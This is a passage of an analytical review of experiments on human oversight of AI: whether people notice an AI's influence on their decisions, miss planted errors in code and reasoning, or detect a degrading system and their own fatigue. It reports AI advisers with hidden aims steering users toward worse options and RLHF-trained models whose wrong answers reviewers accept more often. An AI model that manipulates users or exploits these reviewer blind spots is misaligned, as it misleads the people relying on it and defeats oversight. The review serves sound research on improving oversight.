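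新智元 quotes the Google DeepMind economist Alex Imas calling this a classic case of subconscious manipulation, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

The 15% figure shows that a reader of the analysts' explanations would not learn of the agent's role, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on them as a record of human judgement. It does not estimate how many analysts were unaware of that role, because an analyst could know that the agent had suggested a measure and still leave that out. The analysts had to justify their choices, and a professional justifying the use of yield per hectare will usually explain why it is a good measure. Few would add where they first heard of it, just as few would name the textbook that taught them difference-in-differences. Some may also have thought that crediting the agent would look lazy.

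Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, takes the result to suggest that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. He may well be right, but a person who leaves the AI agent out of a justification hasn't denied relying on it. The estate agents in the anchoring experiment did deny relying on the listing price, whereas the students, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, admitted that it had influenced them.

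The 52% figure is closer to a real self-assessment, but it concerns the recommendation, on which the agent's direct effect was small and uncertain. An analyst who drew the obvious conclusion from the estimate at the last step could fairly call the recommendation their own. They would be wrong only if they also meant that the agent had little influence on the estimate. Nearly half the analysts did not rate the recommendation as more their own.

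To their credit, the analysts also recalled most of their decisions correctly, and they hadn't lost track of the analysis or let the agent make choices without their knowledge. But remembering which method you used is much easier than knowing why you used it, and the estate agents presumably remembered their valuations too.

### Accepting a good argument

One could object that the analysts did nothing wrong by accepting the agent's honest arguments for a defensible option. People accept such arguments from colleagues all the time, and nobody calls it bias. The trial also can't show overreliance in the usual sense, because none of the four decisions had a wrong answer.

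I would be a strange kind of persuasion, though, that worked equally well in both directions.

Most of the analysts found the case for yield per hectare convincing, and most would have found the opposite case convincing if the coin had landed the other way. Each argument may have been good, but the analysts usually heard only one. The researchers wrote that the agent's influence lay in "making the case for only one option", and it seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. It is reasonable for an analyst to be convinced by a good argument, but careless to make the decision without asking for the opposing one.

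Carelessness in choosing between the options mattered because they led to different estimates, and the estimates decided whether the cooperative kept the service. The agent was also consistent when it had no assigned side, so if several teams check each other's work using the same model, they may all make the same debatable choice and take their agreement as confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned of this kind of false consensus.

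So the analysts relied on the AI's advice more than their explanations showed, but it is unclear how many of them knew it. Some were probably persuaded and forgot where the argument came from. Others may have knowingly followed the advice because the cooperative was fictional and the options seemed about equally good.

### When the advice is wrong

Experiments whose questions have right and wrong answers avoid the objection about good arguments. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, also compared students' reliance on AI with their own view of that reliance, which the Anthropic trial did only loosely. Ren studied 342 undergraduates at one Chinese university, in three groups of 114. All answered questions that tested reasoning and the evaluation of information, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One group then gave a final answer straight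 away. The other two first asked ChatGPT the question, with up to two follow-ups, and one of these groups also completed a short reflection exercise before answering.

Students who used ChatGPT without the reflection exercise accepted 62.4% of its incorrect advice. Those who did the exercise accepted 39.7%, and their odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 60% lower. ChatGPT's advice was about equally accurate in both groups, so accuracy does not explain the difference. Ren also found no sign that reflection made students reject advice in general.

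ChatGPT's advice may not have caused all of the 62.4%. The wrong advice was not randomly assigned, since it appeared only on questions ChatGPT got wrong. Those questions may also be hard for students, so some students may have chosen the same wrong answer without ChatGPT. The difference between the two groups is better evidence because the reflection exercise was randomly assigned.

To measure awareness, Ren compared how much students said they relied on the AI with coders' assessments of their reliance from the chat logs. A higher score means a closer match. Students scored 0.41 on average without the exercise and 0.59 with it.

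This supports the idea that people have a poor sense of their own reliance and that a brief pause improves it. But a low awareness score doesn't by itself show overconfidence, because people can misjudge their reliance in either direction. A student who says "I relied on it heavily" after mostly ignoring ChatGPT is as wrong as one who says "hardly at all" after copying everything, but only the second has overrated their resistance.

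The score can also improve without any gain in self-knowledge. Suppose a student always reports relying on ChatGPT for 30% of a decision. If their real reliance is 60%, their error is 30 points. If reflection lowers their real reliance to 40%, the error shrinks to 10 points, though they have given the same answer and learned nothing about themselves. Ren recognizes a version of this problem and, because the two measures overlap, does not claim that better awareness caused the students to accept less bad advice.

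Ren also looked at how students explained their results once they knew which answers were right. Self-serving bias is the tendency to take credit for successes and blame failures on something else, and an AI is easy to blame. An index of this bias was 0.42 among students who used ChatGPT freely and 0.21 among those who reflected. Because of this bias, it matters when reviewers are asked how much an AI influenced them. Once they know how a decision turned out, they may play down the AI's part in a success and play it up after a failure, even if its influence was the same in both.

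The experiment has one author. Its participants were students aged 18 to 24 who received the same small credit however well they did, so they had little reason to be careful. Stakes seem to matter. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that people sought and followed AI advice less when they were rewarded for accuracy and penalized for errors.

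The five experiments, with 3,132 participants in all, used difficult questions chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but they almost stopped doing so when they had access to the AI, even when its advice appeared without their asking for it. They were correct about a third as often as people without AI, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Incentives restored some of their willingness to say "I don't know", but far from all of it.

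Higher confidence doesn't prove that people missed the AI's influence. Someone who thinks, "I had no idea, but the AI is usually right," knows where their answer came from and, as far as they can tell, has good reason to feel surer of it. They have misjudged how reliable the AI is. For an overseer, the result is much the same as missing the influence, because in both cases they don't feel the doubt that would prompt a second look.

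People can also think well of advice that has harmed their decisions. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Before and after consulting an AI adviser, 233 participants rated their options in everyday financial and emotional dilemmas, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Some advisers were neutral. Others had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and some of these also used known influence techniques.

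The advisers with a hidden aim raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option roughly five to eight times. In the financial dilemmas, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants still called the two kinds of misleading adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. So participants as a group noticed some difference between good and bad advice, but far too little to protect them. These ratings don't show whether participants knew how far they had been moved, because a person could call an adviser helpful and still believe, rightly or wrongly, that they had made up their own mind.

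### Ratings before and after a summary

Reported influence is simpler to compare with measured influence in shopping, because people can rate a product, read something about it and rate it again. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the AI-written summaries that Amazon shows above its customer reviews. They asked 278 American adults to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some bin bags. Participants first saw the product description, then either the AI summary or some customer reviews, and then the other. After each stage, they rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it.

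The researchers varied whether the summary and the reviews were positive or negative. They made the negative summaries by reversing the judgements in real ones and leaving the rest of the wording unchanged, so a camera's fast autofocus became slow autofocus. Participants' ratings moved in the direction of the summary, and negative summaries moved them more than positive ones. Order mattered most, with a summary having more influence when people read it before the reviews, while reviews had about the same influence in either position.

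Participants then ranked the description, the AI summary and the reviews by helpfulness. They consistently ranked the reviews above the summary, even in some cases where the summary had changed their ratings more than the reviews had. Wang and colleagues call this "unrecognized reliance".

The design has an advantage over the coin-flip trial because it records both the change in each person's ratings and that person's opinion. But helpfulness is different from influence. A shopper might know that a negative summary had put them off a camera and still find the reviews more helpful because they gave details.

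Measuring influence this way also favours whatever people read first. Suppose someone rates a product 3 out of 5, reads a glowing summary and raises their rating to 5. If they then read equally glowing reviews, their rating can't go higher. The summary appears to have moved them by 2 points and the reviews by none, although the reviews alone might have moved them just as much. Someone who ranks the reviews as more helpful in this case isn't clearly mistaken.

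When the summary and the reviews disagreed, the second source could change people's minds, and participants sided more with the reviews. Their stated preference for reviews was therefore partly accurate, but they seem to have missed how much it mattered that they had read the summary first.

### Separating persuasion from unnoticed deference

An analyst is persuaded when they weigh the agent's reasons and find them convincing, and defers when they choose an option because the agent favours it. Either can go unnoticed, though people often treat persuasion as conscious and deference as unconscious. An analyst may defer deliberately because they think the agent has probably seen more datasets, or may be persuaded by an argument and later remember it as their own idea. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether the advice worked through persuasion or deference, and whether the person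 knew it had influenced them.

To find out how the agent's advice worked, researchers could keep the coin flip and vary the reasons. Some analysts would get only the agent's preference, some would get it with good reasons, and others with poor ones. If the preference alone moved choices by 40 points and the preference with good reasons moved them by 72, the reasons would account for the extra 32. If poor reasons worked as well as good ones, the analysts could hardly have been weighing them. Another group could get the agent's preference along with the best case for both options, which would show how much of the effect depends on hearing only one side.

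To find out whether people know how far an AI's advice has moved them, researchers need to ask about influence directly, in the same units they use to measure it. They could ask, "If the agent had favoured the other option, would you still have chosen this one?" In the Anthropic trial, the correct answer was no for about 72% of decisions. If analysts had answered no for only 30%, they would have understated the agent's influence by 42 percentage points. This would be a proper calibration gap for the group, even though nobody could tell which answers were wrong.

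To identify who misjudged the advice's effect on them, researchers need a record of what each person thought before receiving it. But asking for a provisional choice may change how people respond to the advice, because it makes them form a view and gives them something to defend. Researchers could test for this by asking a random half of the participants for a provisional choice and checking whether the agent influenced that half less. They should also make it safe to admit following the agent, and ask about its influence before participants learn how their decisions turned out, so that the results don't affect their answers.

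Even this would measure only what people believe afterwards. To learn whether overseers overrate their resistance, researchers would also have to describe the task beforehand and ask each person how often they expected to end up on the agent's side if a coin flip decided which side the agent took. Someone who expects the agent to have no effect should say 50%. The analysts in the trial could then have compared that forecast with 86%.

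## Do reviewers know when they have missed an error?

Reviewers who miss an error might still sense that the check went badly, perhaps because they rushed or didn't quite understand the output. To test whether that sense is reliable, researchers plant known errors, ask reviewers how confident they are, and see whether those who missed an error are less confident than those who caught it.

### A coding agent with planted defects

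In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants worked on two rounds of three tasks, each a short Python function, such as one that tidies up a class timetable. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code with a visible failure for the third. A visible failure made the supplied checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. Participants could not submit their work until the checks passed, so they had to deal with visible failures, but nothing forced them to look for silent defects.

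Participants could read the code, change it, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. After each task, they rated their confidence and thoroughness. Between the rounds, they learned how their first three solutions had done.

One function had to calculate what each club member owed. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't count. The agent's code ignored refunds as if they were cancelled charges.

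Suppose a reviewer tests this code with an approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20. The faulty code correctly returns $50. The reviewer has tested one of the trickier rules and may feel reassured, but this test could not have exposed the defect. A test with an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 would expose it, because the right total is zero and the code still returns $50.

A test can reveal a defect only if the defect changes the test's result. To choose such a test, reviewers have to imagine how the code might be wrong. A test that could never have found the defect passes whether or not the defect is there, so reviewers can easily gain confidence from a check that gave them very little evidence.

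The refund defect was the easiest of the six, and 9 of the 12 people who encountered it resolved it. In the timetable task, the agent was supposed to merge classes that overlapped in the same room, but its code also merged classes that ran back to back. A reviewer could expose this by entering one class ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00. Only one of 12 participants resolved this defect, yet their average confidence was 4.08 out of 5.

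### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in all 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result. Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 tasks, produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in 35, and resolved it in 28, including two where they found it without a targeted test. The other 43 attempts ended at different points.

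| Where the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 |
| Produced revealing evidence, but did not recognise the defect | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In many of the general checks, participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. One participant said afterwards that when the tests passed, he assumed the solution was correct. Another noticed that the "supplied example did not test case-insensitive behavior", tested that behaviour separately, and found that the code failed.

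The table also helps to interpret participants' confidence, which they rated 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 failed tasks. In four of the 43, participants had recognised the defect, so they had not missed it. Even if they were highly confident in all four, they were also highly confident in 30 of the 39 tasks where they did miss the defect. In 33 of those 39, they had done at least some extra checking, which gave them a reason to feel confident.

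### Thoroughness, feedback and skill

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. They were higher for the defects participants caught, and they rose when someone spent longer than usual on a task (a correlation of 0.26) or ran the code more often than usual (0.16). These two correlations were weak and held only within each person. Someone who gave high ratings throughout did not reliably check more than someone who gave low ones. A manager therefore couldn't find the most careful reviewer by comparing ratings, but reviewers might learn something by asking themselves whether a check met their usual standard.

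Hindsight may explain part of this result. Participants who had just found and fixed a defect knew that their checking had worked, so they had good reason to call it thorough. Fixing the defect also took time, which may partly explain why participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A stricter test would include only people who found nothing wrong, and compare those who had missed a defect with those who had approved correct code. If the first group rated their checking lower, reviewers could use a low rating as a warning that they might have missed an error.

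After participants saw their first-round results, their average confidence on tasks with silent defects hardly moved, from 4.17 to 4.09, but they resolved 18 of 35 defects, up from 10 of 36. Confidence and results came closer together only because the results improved. Participants did extra checking about equally often in both rounds but recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%, so their checks had become better. Everyone received feedback, so ordinary practice could also explain the improvement.

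*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports an experiment in which people had to tell which of two texts a human had written. Average confidence was about the same with and without feedback (4.2 and 4.3 out of 7), but people who had received feedback were right more often when they felt sure. Although spotting an AI's style is a different skill from finding its mistakes, the result suggests that feedback can make people's confidence a better guide to whether they are right, without lowering it overall.

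In the coding experiment, more skilled participants resolved more of their silent defects. The six self-described beginners resolved about 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. The less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident, so beginners may have overrated their work the most, though six people are too few to be sure. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect.

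A recent visible failure may also have made participants more alert. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when the agent had written correct code in between. Dissanayake and colleagues cautiously suggest that the failure briefly prompted closer checking. But participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure resolved about 39%. If the only change had been that this extra care wore off, the rate should have fallen to about 39%, not 9%. The 9% comes from only six people, so chance or the choice of tasks probably accounts for much of the difference.

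### Judging code without having to fix it

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. For each of ten examples, participants saw a working function with an assertion about it, decided whether the assertion was correct, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

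One function returned the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, it should return a single 1. The faulty assertion checked for two 1s, so it would have failed when the function worked correctly. Of the people who saw this assertion, 10% recognised that it was wrong, whereas 92% recognised that the correct assertion for the same function was right.

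Overall, participants correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. The 49% is somewhat better than chance, because participants approved about 62% of all assertions, and approving that share at random would have caught only about 38% of the incorrect ones. So they had some ability to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, but they also tended to approve.

Their average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether their own judgement was right or wrong, so it gave no sign that they knew when they had missed an error. However, they took longer when they caught a faulty assertion (123 seconds) than when they accepted one (97 seconds). Because they didn't have to fix the errors they found, this is better evidence than the coding experiment that successful checks tend to take longer.

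Participants also rated how completely each assertion described the function, and gave the correct ones slightly higher scores (2.66 against 2.35). As with thoroughness in the coding experiment, answers to a more specific question contained information that the confidence ratings lacked. Reviewers may notice signs of an error without becoming less confident.

Kaufman and Murali designed the experiment to study comments on code and found the difference between correct and incorrect assertions incidentally. They had no human-written assertions for comparison, so people may find faulty logic hard to spot whoever wrote it. In follow-up sessions, ten other programmers thought aloud. They relied partly on intuition in 12 of 50 judgements and got seven of those 12 wrong. One said of an assertion, "I can't think of how I'm not right."

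### How fluent output raises confidence

Fluency is how easy an output is to read and understand, whether or not it is correct. Readers who can't check every step rely on other signs of quality, such as clear sentences, an orderly argument and a reason for each claim. These signs are some evidence of quality in human writing, because people who don't understand a subject often write about it vaguely or contradict themselves. But a language model can write as clearly when it is wrong as when it is right, so its fluency can raise readers' confidence in both correct and faulty answers without helping them tell which is which.

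Suppose a reviewer approves 70% of correct outputs and 50% of faulty ones, and that both figures rise by 10 percentage points when the outputs are better written. If half the outputs are faulty, the reviewer's accuracy stays at 60%, but the share of faulty outputs they catch falls from 50% to 40%. If only a tenth are faulty, the catch rate falls by the same amount while accuracy rises from 68% to 76%, so a reviewer who judged themselves by accuracy would think they had improved.

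Fluent output also gives readers fewer reasons to stop and check. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) asked novice software engineering students to assess AI outputs in 962 exchanges, and they called 82% of them perfect. When a student noticed minor flaws, their confidence in their own assessment fell by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. The study does not establish how many of the "perfect" outputs were perfect, but it suggests that missed errors do little to lower confidence because a flaw can make readers doubtful only if they notice something odd.

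### Experiments with length, tone and missing steps

Kaufman and Murali tested this by adding AI-written comments to some assertions. Some comments described the assertion exactly, while others left out one of its conditions, such as the rule against repeats. Participants were more confident with incomplete comments (4.25) than with none (3.99), but they were no more accurate. They judged 54% of assertions correctly with incomplete comments and 63% with none, although that difference may be due to chance. Exact comments didn't clearly improve accuracy either.

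In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people each estimated the probability that a language model had answered each of 40 questions correctly. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words, some with a short one, and some with only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is A". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers.

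Longer explanations did not make people better at telling which answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People reached 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare phrases. The models' internal probabilities reached about 75–78% on the same kinds of questions, so they contained much better information about likely errors than the explanations conveyed.

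These ratings measure people's confidence in the AI and, indirectly, in their own checking. Someone who approves an answer and gives it a 90% chance of being right expects nine out of ten such approvals to be correct. In the earlier part of the study, where the models explained their multiple-choice answers in their usual way, people's main mistake was overestimating these chances.

The model's wording also had a large effect. People were less confident when the model wrote "I am not sure", and their ratings were more accurate when Steyvers and colleagues counted only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The participants' own answers did not improve, however, and knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who can't work out a better one.

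A confident tone may also make people less likely to find fault, without making them feel more trusting. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture and a short text about a moral situation, along with an AI's judgement and reasoning. The reasoning sounded hesitant, neutral or confident, and some of it had a planted flaw. Compared with neutral wording, confident wording cut the odds that people reported an error by about 39%. For example, if 60% would have reported an error with neutral wording, about 48% would have with confident wording.

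Confident wording barely changed how much people agreed with the AI or how much they said they trusted it, but they checked less successfully. Watching for a growing feeling of trust would therefore have given them little warning. However, the 39% also reflects responses to reasoning with no planted flaw, which 15.5% of readers wrongly said contained an error, so confident wording may have reduced false alarms too.

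People reported an error in 69% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and in 66% where it included invented details, but in only 39% where it left out an important step. Omissions were similarly hard to notice in the incomplete comments on code. Readers can object to a contradiction or an invented detail because it is in the text, but they have to work out for themselves what is missing.

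### Evidence against a simple link

Errors can be easier to find in a medium-length answer than in a short or long one. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge a language model's answers to 15 reasoning questions. The team estimated that participants would recognise a wrong answer as wrong 25% of the time if it was short, 54% if it was medium-length and 31% if it was long. They suggest that a medium-length explanation gives people enough to examine without overwhelming them.

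The evidence for an ideal length is weak. Only seven answers were wrong, two or three in each length category, and the medium-length ones may have been easier to recognize as wrong. The planted errors were also unusual, because the reasoning was correct but the conclusion was the opposite of what it supported. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end." A reader could catch that kind of error by following the argument, but that would help little if the argument was wrong but consistent.

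*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of how a chatbot's warmth and use of personal context affect people's reliance on it, found no link between the length or readability of the answers and its measure of how much people's confidence changed. This counts against the idea that any easily read text makes people more confident. But the researchers did not vary length and readability separately, and adding personal context lengthened the answers by only 21 words. The longest and shortest versions in the Steyvers experiment differed by several times as much.

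The results in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, are also less negative than the title suggests. In the study, 125 people with a high-school education received difficult science and mathematics problems, each with an AI's answer. Few could solve the problems themselves, and half the AI's answers were wrong. A fifth of the participants saw only the answers, and the rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation.

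| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 53% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this. People who saw the model's full reasoning were much more likely to accept correct answers but barely more likely to accept wrong ones, so the reasoning did inform them. The results for an argument in favour of the answer fit the conclusion better, because people caught fewer wrong answers with it than with no explanation. People caught the most wrong answers when they saw arguments on both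 sides. But each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

### Models trained to win approval

Developers train many language models partly by rewarding answers that people approve of. If people sometimes approve of answers because they look right, this training could make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing human reviews of a model's work from before and after such training.

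The reviewers were 35 people who answered reading-comprehension questions with the help of a model, and 10 students who judged computer programs. Training the models hardly improved their accuracy, but reviewers approved their work more often. On one set of reading questions, the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose from 41% to 65%. On another set, where the model was trained with a different reward, it rose from 47% to 70%. For faulty programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

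The reviewers put in no less effort after the model's training than before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and on the programming tasks they spent slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But faulty programs from the trained model often passed every test a reviewer had written, while those from the earlier model usually failed the first. Reviewers who judged the trained model's programs by their own effort would have had good reason to feel thorough, because the problem was which tests they chose.

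Reviewers also became surer of some mistakes. On the reading questions, they more often approved wrong answers with 100% confidence. On the programming tasks, they approved faulty code more often with 75% confidence than with 100%, perhaps because they knew the programs were hard to check. That suggests some awareness of their limits, but not enough to stop them approving the code. The payment scheme discouraged people from answering 50%, so their ratings can't be read as exact probabilities.

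Later work casts serious doubt on whether ordinary training would produce such misleading models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original study's software had cut the stories for the reading questions so short that the model usually could not have worked out the answer. The automated judge that rewarded the model never saw the stories. Under these conditions, a model can earn more reward by sounding convincing but not by being right. When they corrected these problems in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%.

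The critics did not repeat the human reviews, and their criticism leaves that evidence largely intact. Reviewers working just as hard accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers, regardless of how the models had become so persuasive. It is unclear how often companies' usual training methods cause this problem.

### Noticing that the machine has got worse

Reviewers who miss individual errors might still realise that a system is becoming unreliable. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study of this, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). In the study, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers reduced the AI's accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%, without telling the physicians.

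The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. They would have done better by accepting every answer when the AI was at its best, and by rejecting every answer when it was at its worst. They seem to have relied on it too little at first and too much later, as we would expect if they could not tell how good it was.

Only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse. When asked directly, 37.5% (18 of 48) said it had, though some may have said so because the question suggested it. Yet the AI was always wrong by then, and the physicians' final answers were right about 58% of the time, so most of those answers must have differed from the AI's. Even if the 18 who reported a decline got every case right, the 30 who did not must have rejected about a third of the AI's answers for the average to reach 58%.

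They may have treated each disagreement as an isolated case, or wondered whether they had misheard the sound. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. To notice a decline, people must also remember how often they disagreed with the system earlier, and few would keep track of that while making diagnoses.

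One group of physicians classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think for themselves. It did not improve their performance. In the final stage they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Each group had few physicians, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

It might also reflect the design of the final stage, in which the researchers deliberately mismatched what physicians heard and what they saw on the screen. A physician misled by the mismatch could have settled on a wrong answer and then seen the AI apparently confirm it. Judging first protects people only when their own judgement is sound. In Ren's experiment, by contrast, students did the reflection exercise after seeing ChatGPT's answer, and they accepted less of its wrong advice.

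Neely points out that the test covered a single diagnostic skill, that 38% of the physicians were still in training, and that AI systems seldom fail so abruptly. But an abrupt failure should be easier to notice than a slow one. If most physicians did not report that an AI's accuracy had fallen from 90% to zero within one experiment, overseers probably can't rely on their own impressions to notice when a system has become slightly worse over several months.

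## Do people notice when fatigue weakens their checking?

Most of the physicians in the heart-sound study did not report that their AI had become unreliable. Overseers also need to notice when they become unreliable themselves. People miss rare faults after watching for a long time, have brief lapses of attention after losing sleep, and learn to approve requests without reading them after a run of harmless ones. Long watching can feel boring or stressful and lost sleep makes people sleepy, but someone who clicks "approve" for the fiftieth time may feel fresh. People may therefore notice one of these problems and miss another.

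### Watching for something rare

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a shift. He had people sit alone for two hours and watch a pointer move around a plain clock face, one step every second. They had to press a key when the pointer occasionally jumped two steps. They missed a larger share of these double jumps after the first half hour than during it, although the jumps were no harder to see.

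*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists conditions that researchers have since linked to this vigilance decrement, including long or dull tasks, poor displays and rare signals, but also sustained high workload. The list is mixed because researchers disagree about the cause. One view is that watching demands so little that attention drifts, and *Underload on the Road* applies this view to drivers of partly automated cars. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued the opposite in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). They pointed out that people rate these tasks as demanding and find them stressful, and that blood flow in the brain declines as detection gets worse.

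If watching is hard work, overseers can take the strain as a warning, but they can't tell from it how many faults they have missed. They are less likely to notice when their attention drifts, because noticing a lapse takes attention.

Rare faults are also harder to catch for a reason unrelated to fatigue. Suppose faulty outputs look more suspicious on average, but some good outputs look more suspicious than some faulty ones. A reviewer has to decide how suspicious an output must look before they reject it. When half the outputs are faulty, moderate suspicion is enough. When one in a hundred is faulty, most moderately suspicious outputs are fine, so a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible will need stronger grounds to reject one.

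The standard model of such decisions, signal detection theory, gives the best threshold as

threshold = d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d

where p is the share of outputs that are faulty and d is how far apart sound and faulty outputs are on the scale of suspicion, in standard deviations. With d = 2, the results are:

| Share of outputs that are faulty | Faults caught | Sound outputs rejected | Judgements that are right |
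|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% | 93% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 99% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling sound outputs from faulty ones in every row. As faults become rarer, the reviewer catches a much smaller share of them, but doesn't feel any less sharp and is right more often overall. Real reviewers should reject outputs more readily than this, since missing a fault usually does more harm than a false alarm. But they also get less feedback when faults are rare. Someone who meets one fault a month would need years to learn whether they catch 50% of them or 90%.

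Psychologists disagree about how far the decline in vigilance seen in the laboratory carries over to real jobs. Peter Hancock has argued that experimenters partly create it by making people stare at displays that nobody would choose to watch. Most overseers of AI have more freedom than Mackworth's volunteers. A code reviewer, for example, can run the program, ask the agent a question or read the difficult part first. Approving a long series of commands is much more like Mackworth's clock-watching task.

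Studies of driving are somewhat closer to real work. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which people supervising a simulated self-driving car reacted more slowly as a 40-minute drive went on. It also cites a test-track study in which drivers of a partly automated car grew sleepier over 45 minutes. The decline therefore also occurs outside tests that use clock faces, though neither study took place in ordinary traffic.

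### Drivers who rated their own alertness

In three experiments with 59 people in total, Flynn-Evans and colleagues compared how sleepy people felt with how they performed. Each person drove a simulated car for about 48 minutes and supervised a self-driving one for the same time, in random order. After each drive, they rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska scale, which runs from 1 (very alert) to 9 (fighting sleep), and took a five-minute reaction test in which responses slower than half a second counted as lapses.

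| Experiment | Sleepiness after driving | Sleepiness after supervising | Lapses after driving | Lapses after supervising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.35 | 6.88 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Repeat | 5.45 | 6.63 | 0.63 | 1.68 |
| With music | 4.74 | 5.89 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

People noticed that supervising had made them sleepier. In the first two experiments their attention also got worse, though only nine people in the first gave usable reaction times. In the third, where they listened to music of their choice, they felt sleepier but didn't have more lapses in attention.

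The supervisors were probably right that they were sleepy, so music had probably not made them too pessimistic. While supervising, they made about six slow rolling eye movements on average, a sign of drifting towards sleep, compared with fewer than one while driving. The short test afterwards may have been enough to wake them up. Either way, they had some awareness of their condition.

People seem to misjudge their own alertness late in a long, monotonous task. Schmidt, Kincses and colleagues, in *Assessing Drivers’ Vigilance State During Monotonous Driving* (2007), studied people driving on a monotonous motorway for three hours in the daytime. For most of the drive, the drivers felt steadily worse as their slowest reactions became slower and their brain activity showed declining alertness. Towards the end they felt better, but neither their reactions nor the physiological measures improved.

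Schmidt, Schrauf and colleagues (2009) followed this up on real roads in *Drivers' misjudgement of vigilance state during prolonged monotonous daytime driving*. Drivers may have felt more alert near the end because knowing they had almost finished cheered them up. An overseer with ten items left to check may feel the same lift and mistake it for recovered attention.

Asking people about their alertness may itself restore it, so Schmidt and colleagues examined this effect in a separate four-hour road study, *The short-term effect of verbally assessing drivers' state on vigilance indices* (2011).

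In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, Krupinski and colleagues (2010) had radiologists look for fractures in X-rays before and after a day's work. By the end of the day, the radiologists were less accurate and said they were more tired. But a radiologist could accurately report being tired and still believe that it doesn't affect their reading of X-rays. Airport screeners could hold the same belief about a long shift, and a tiredness questionnaire wouldn't reveal it.

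### Two weeks of short nights

The clearest comparison of felt and measured decline comes from Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003), in *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness*. They kept 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38 under continuous observation in a laboratory. All participants had three normal days first, as a baseline. Some then had eight, six or four hours in bed each night for 14 nights, assigned at random, while others went without sleep for three nights.

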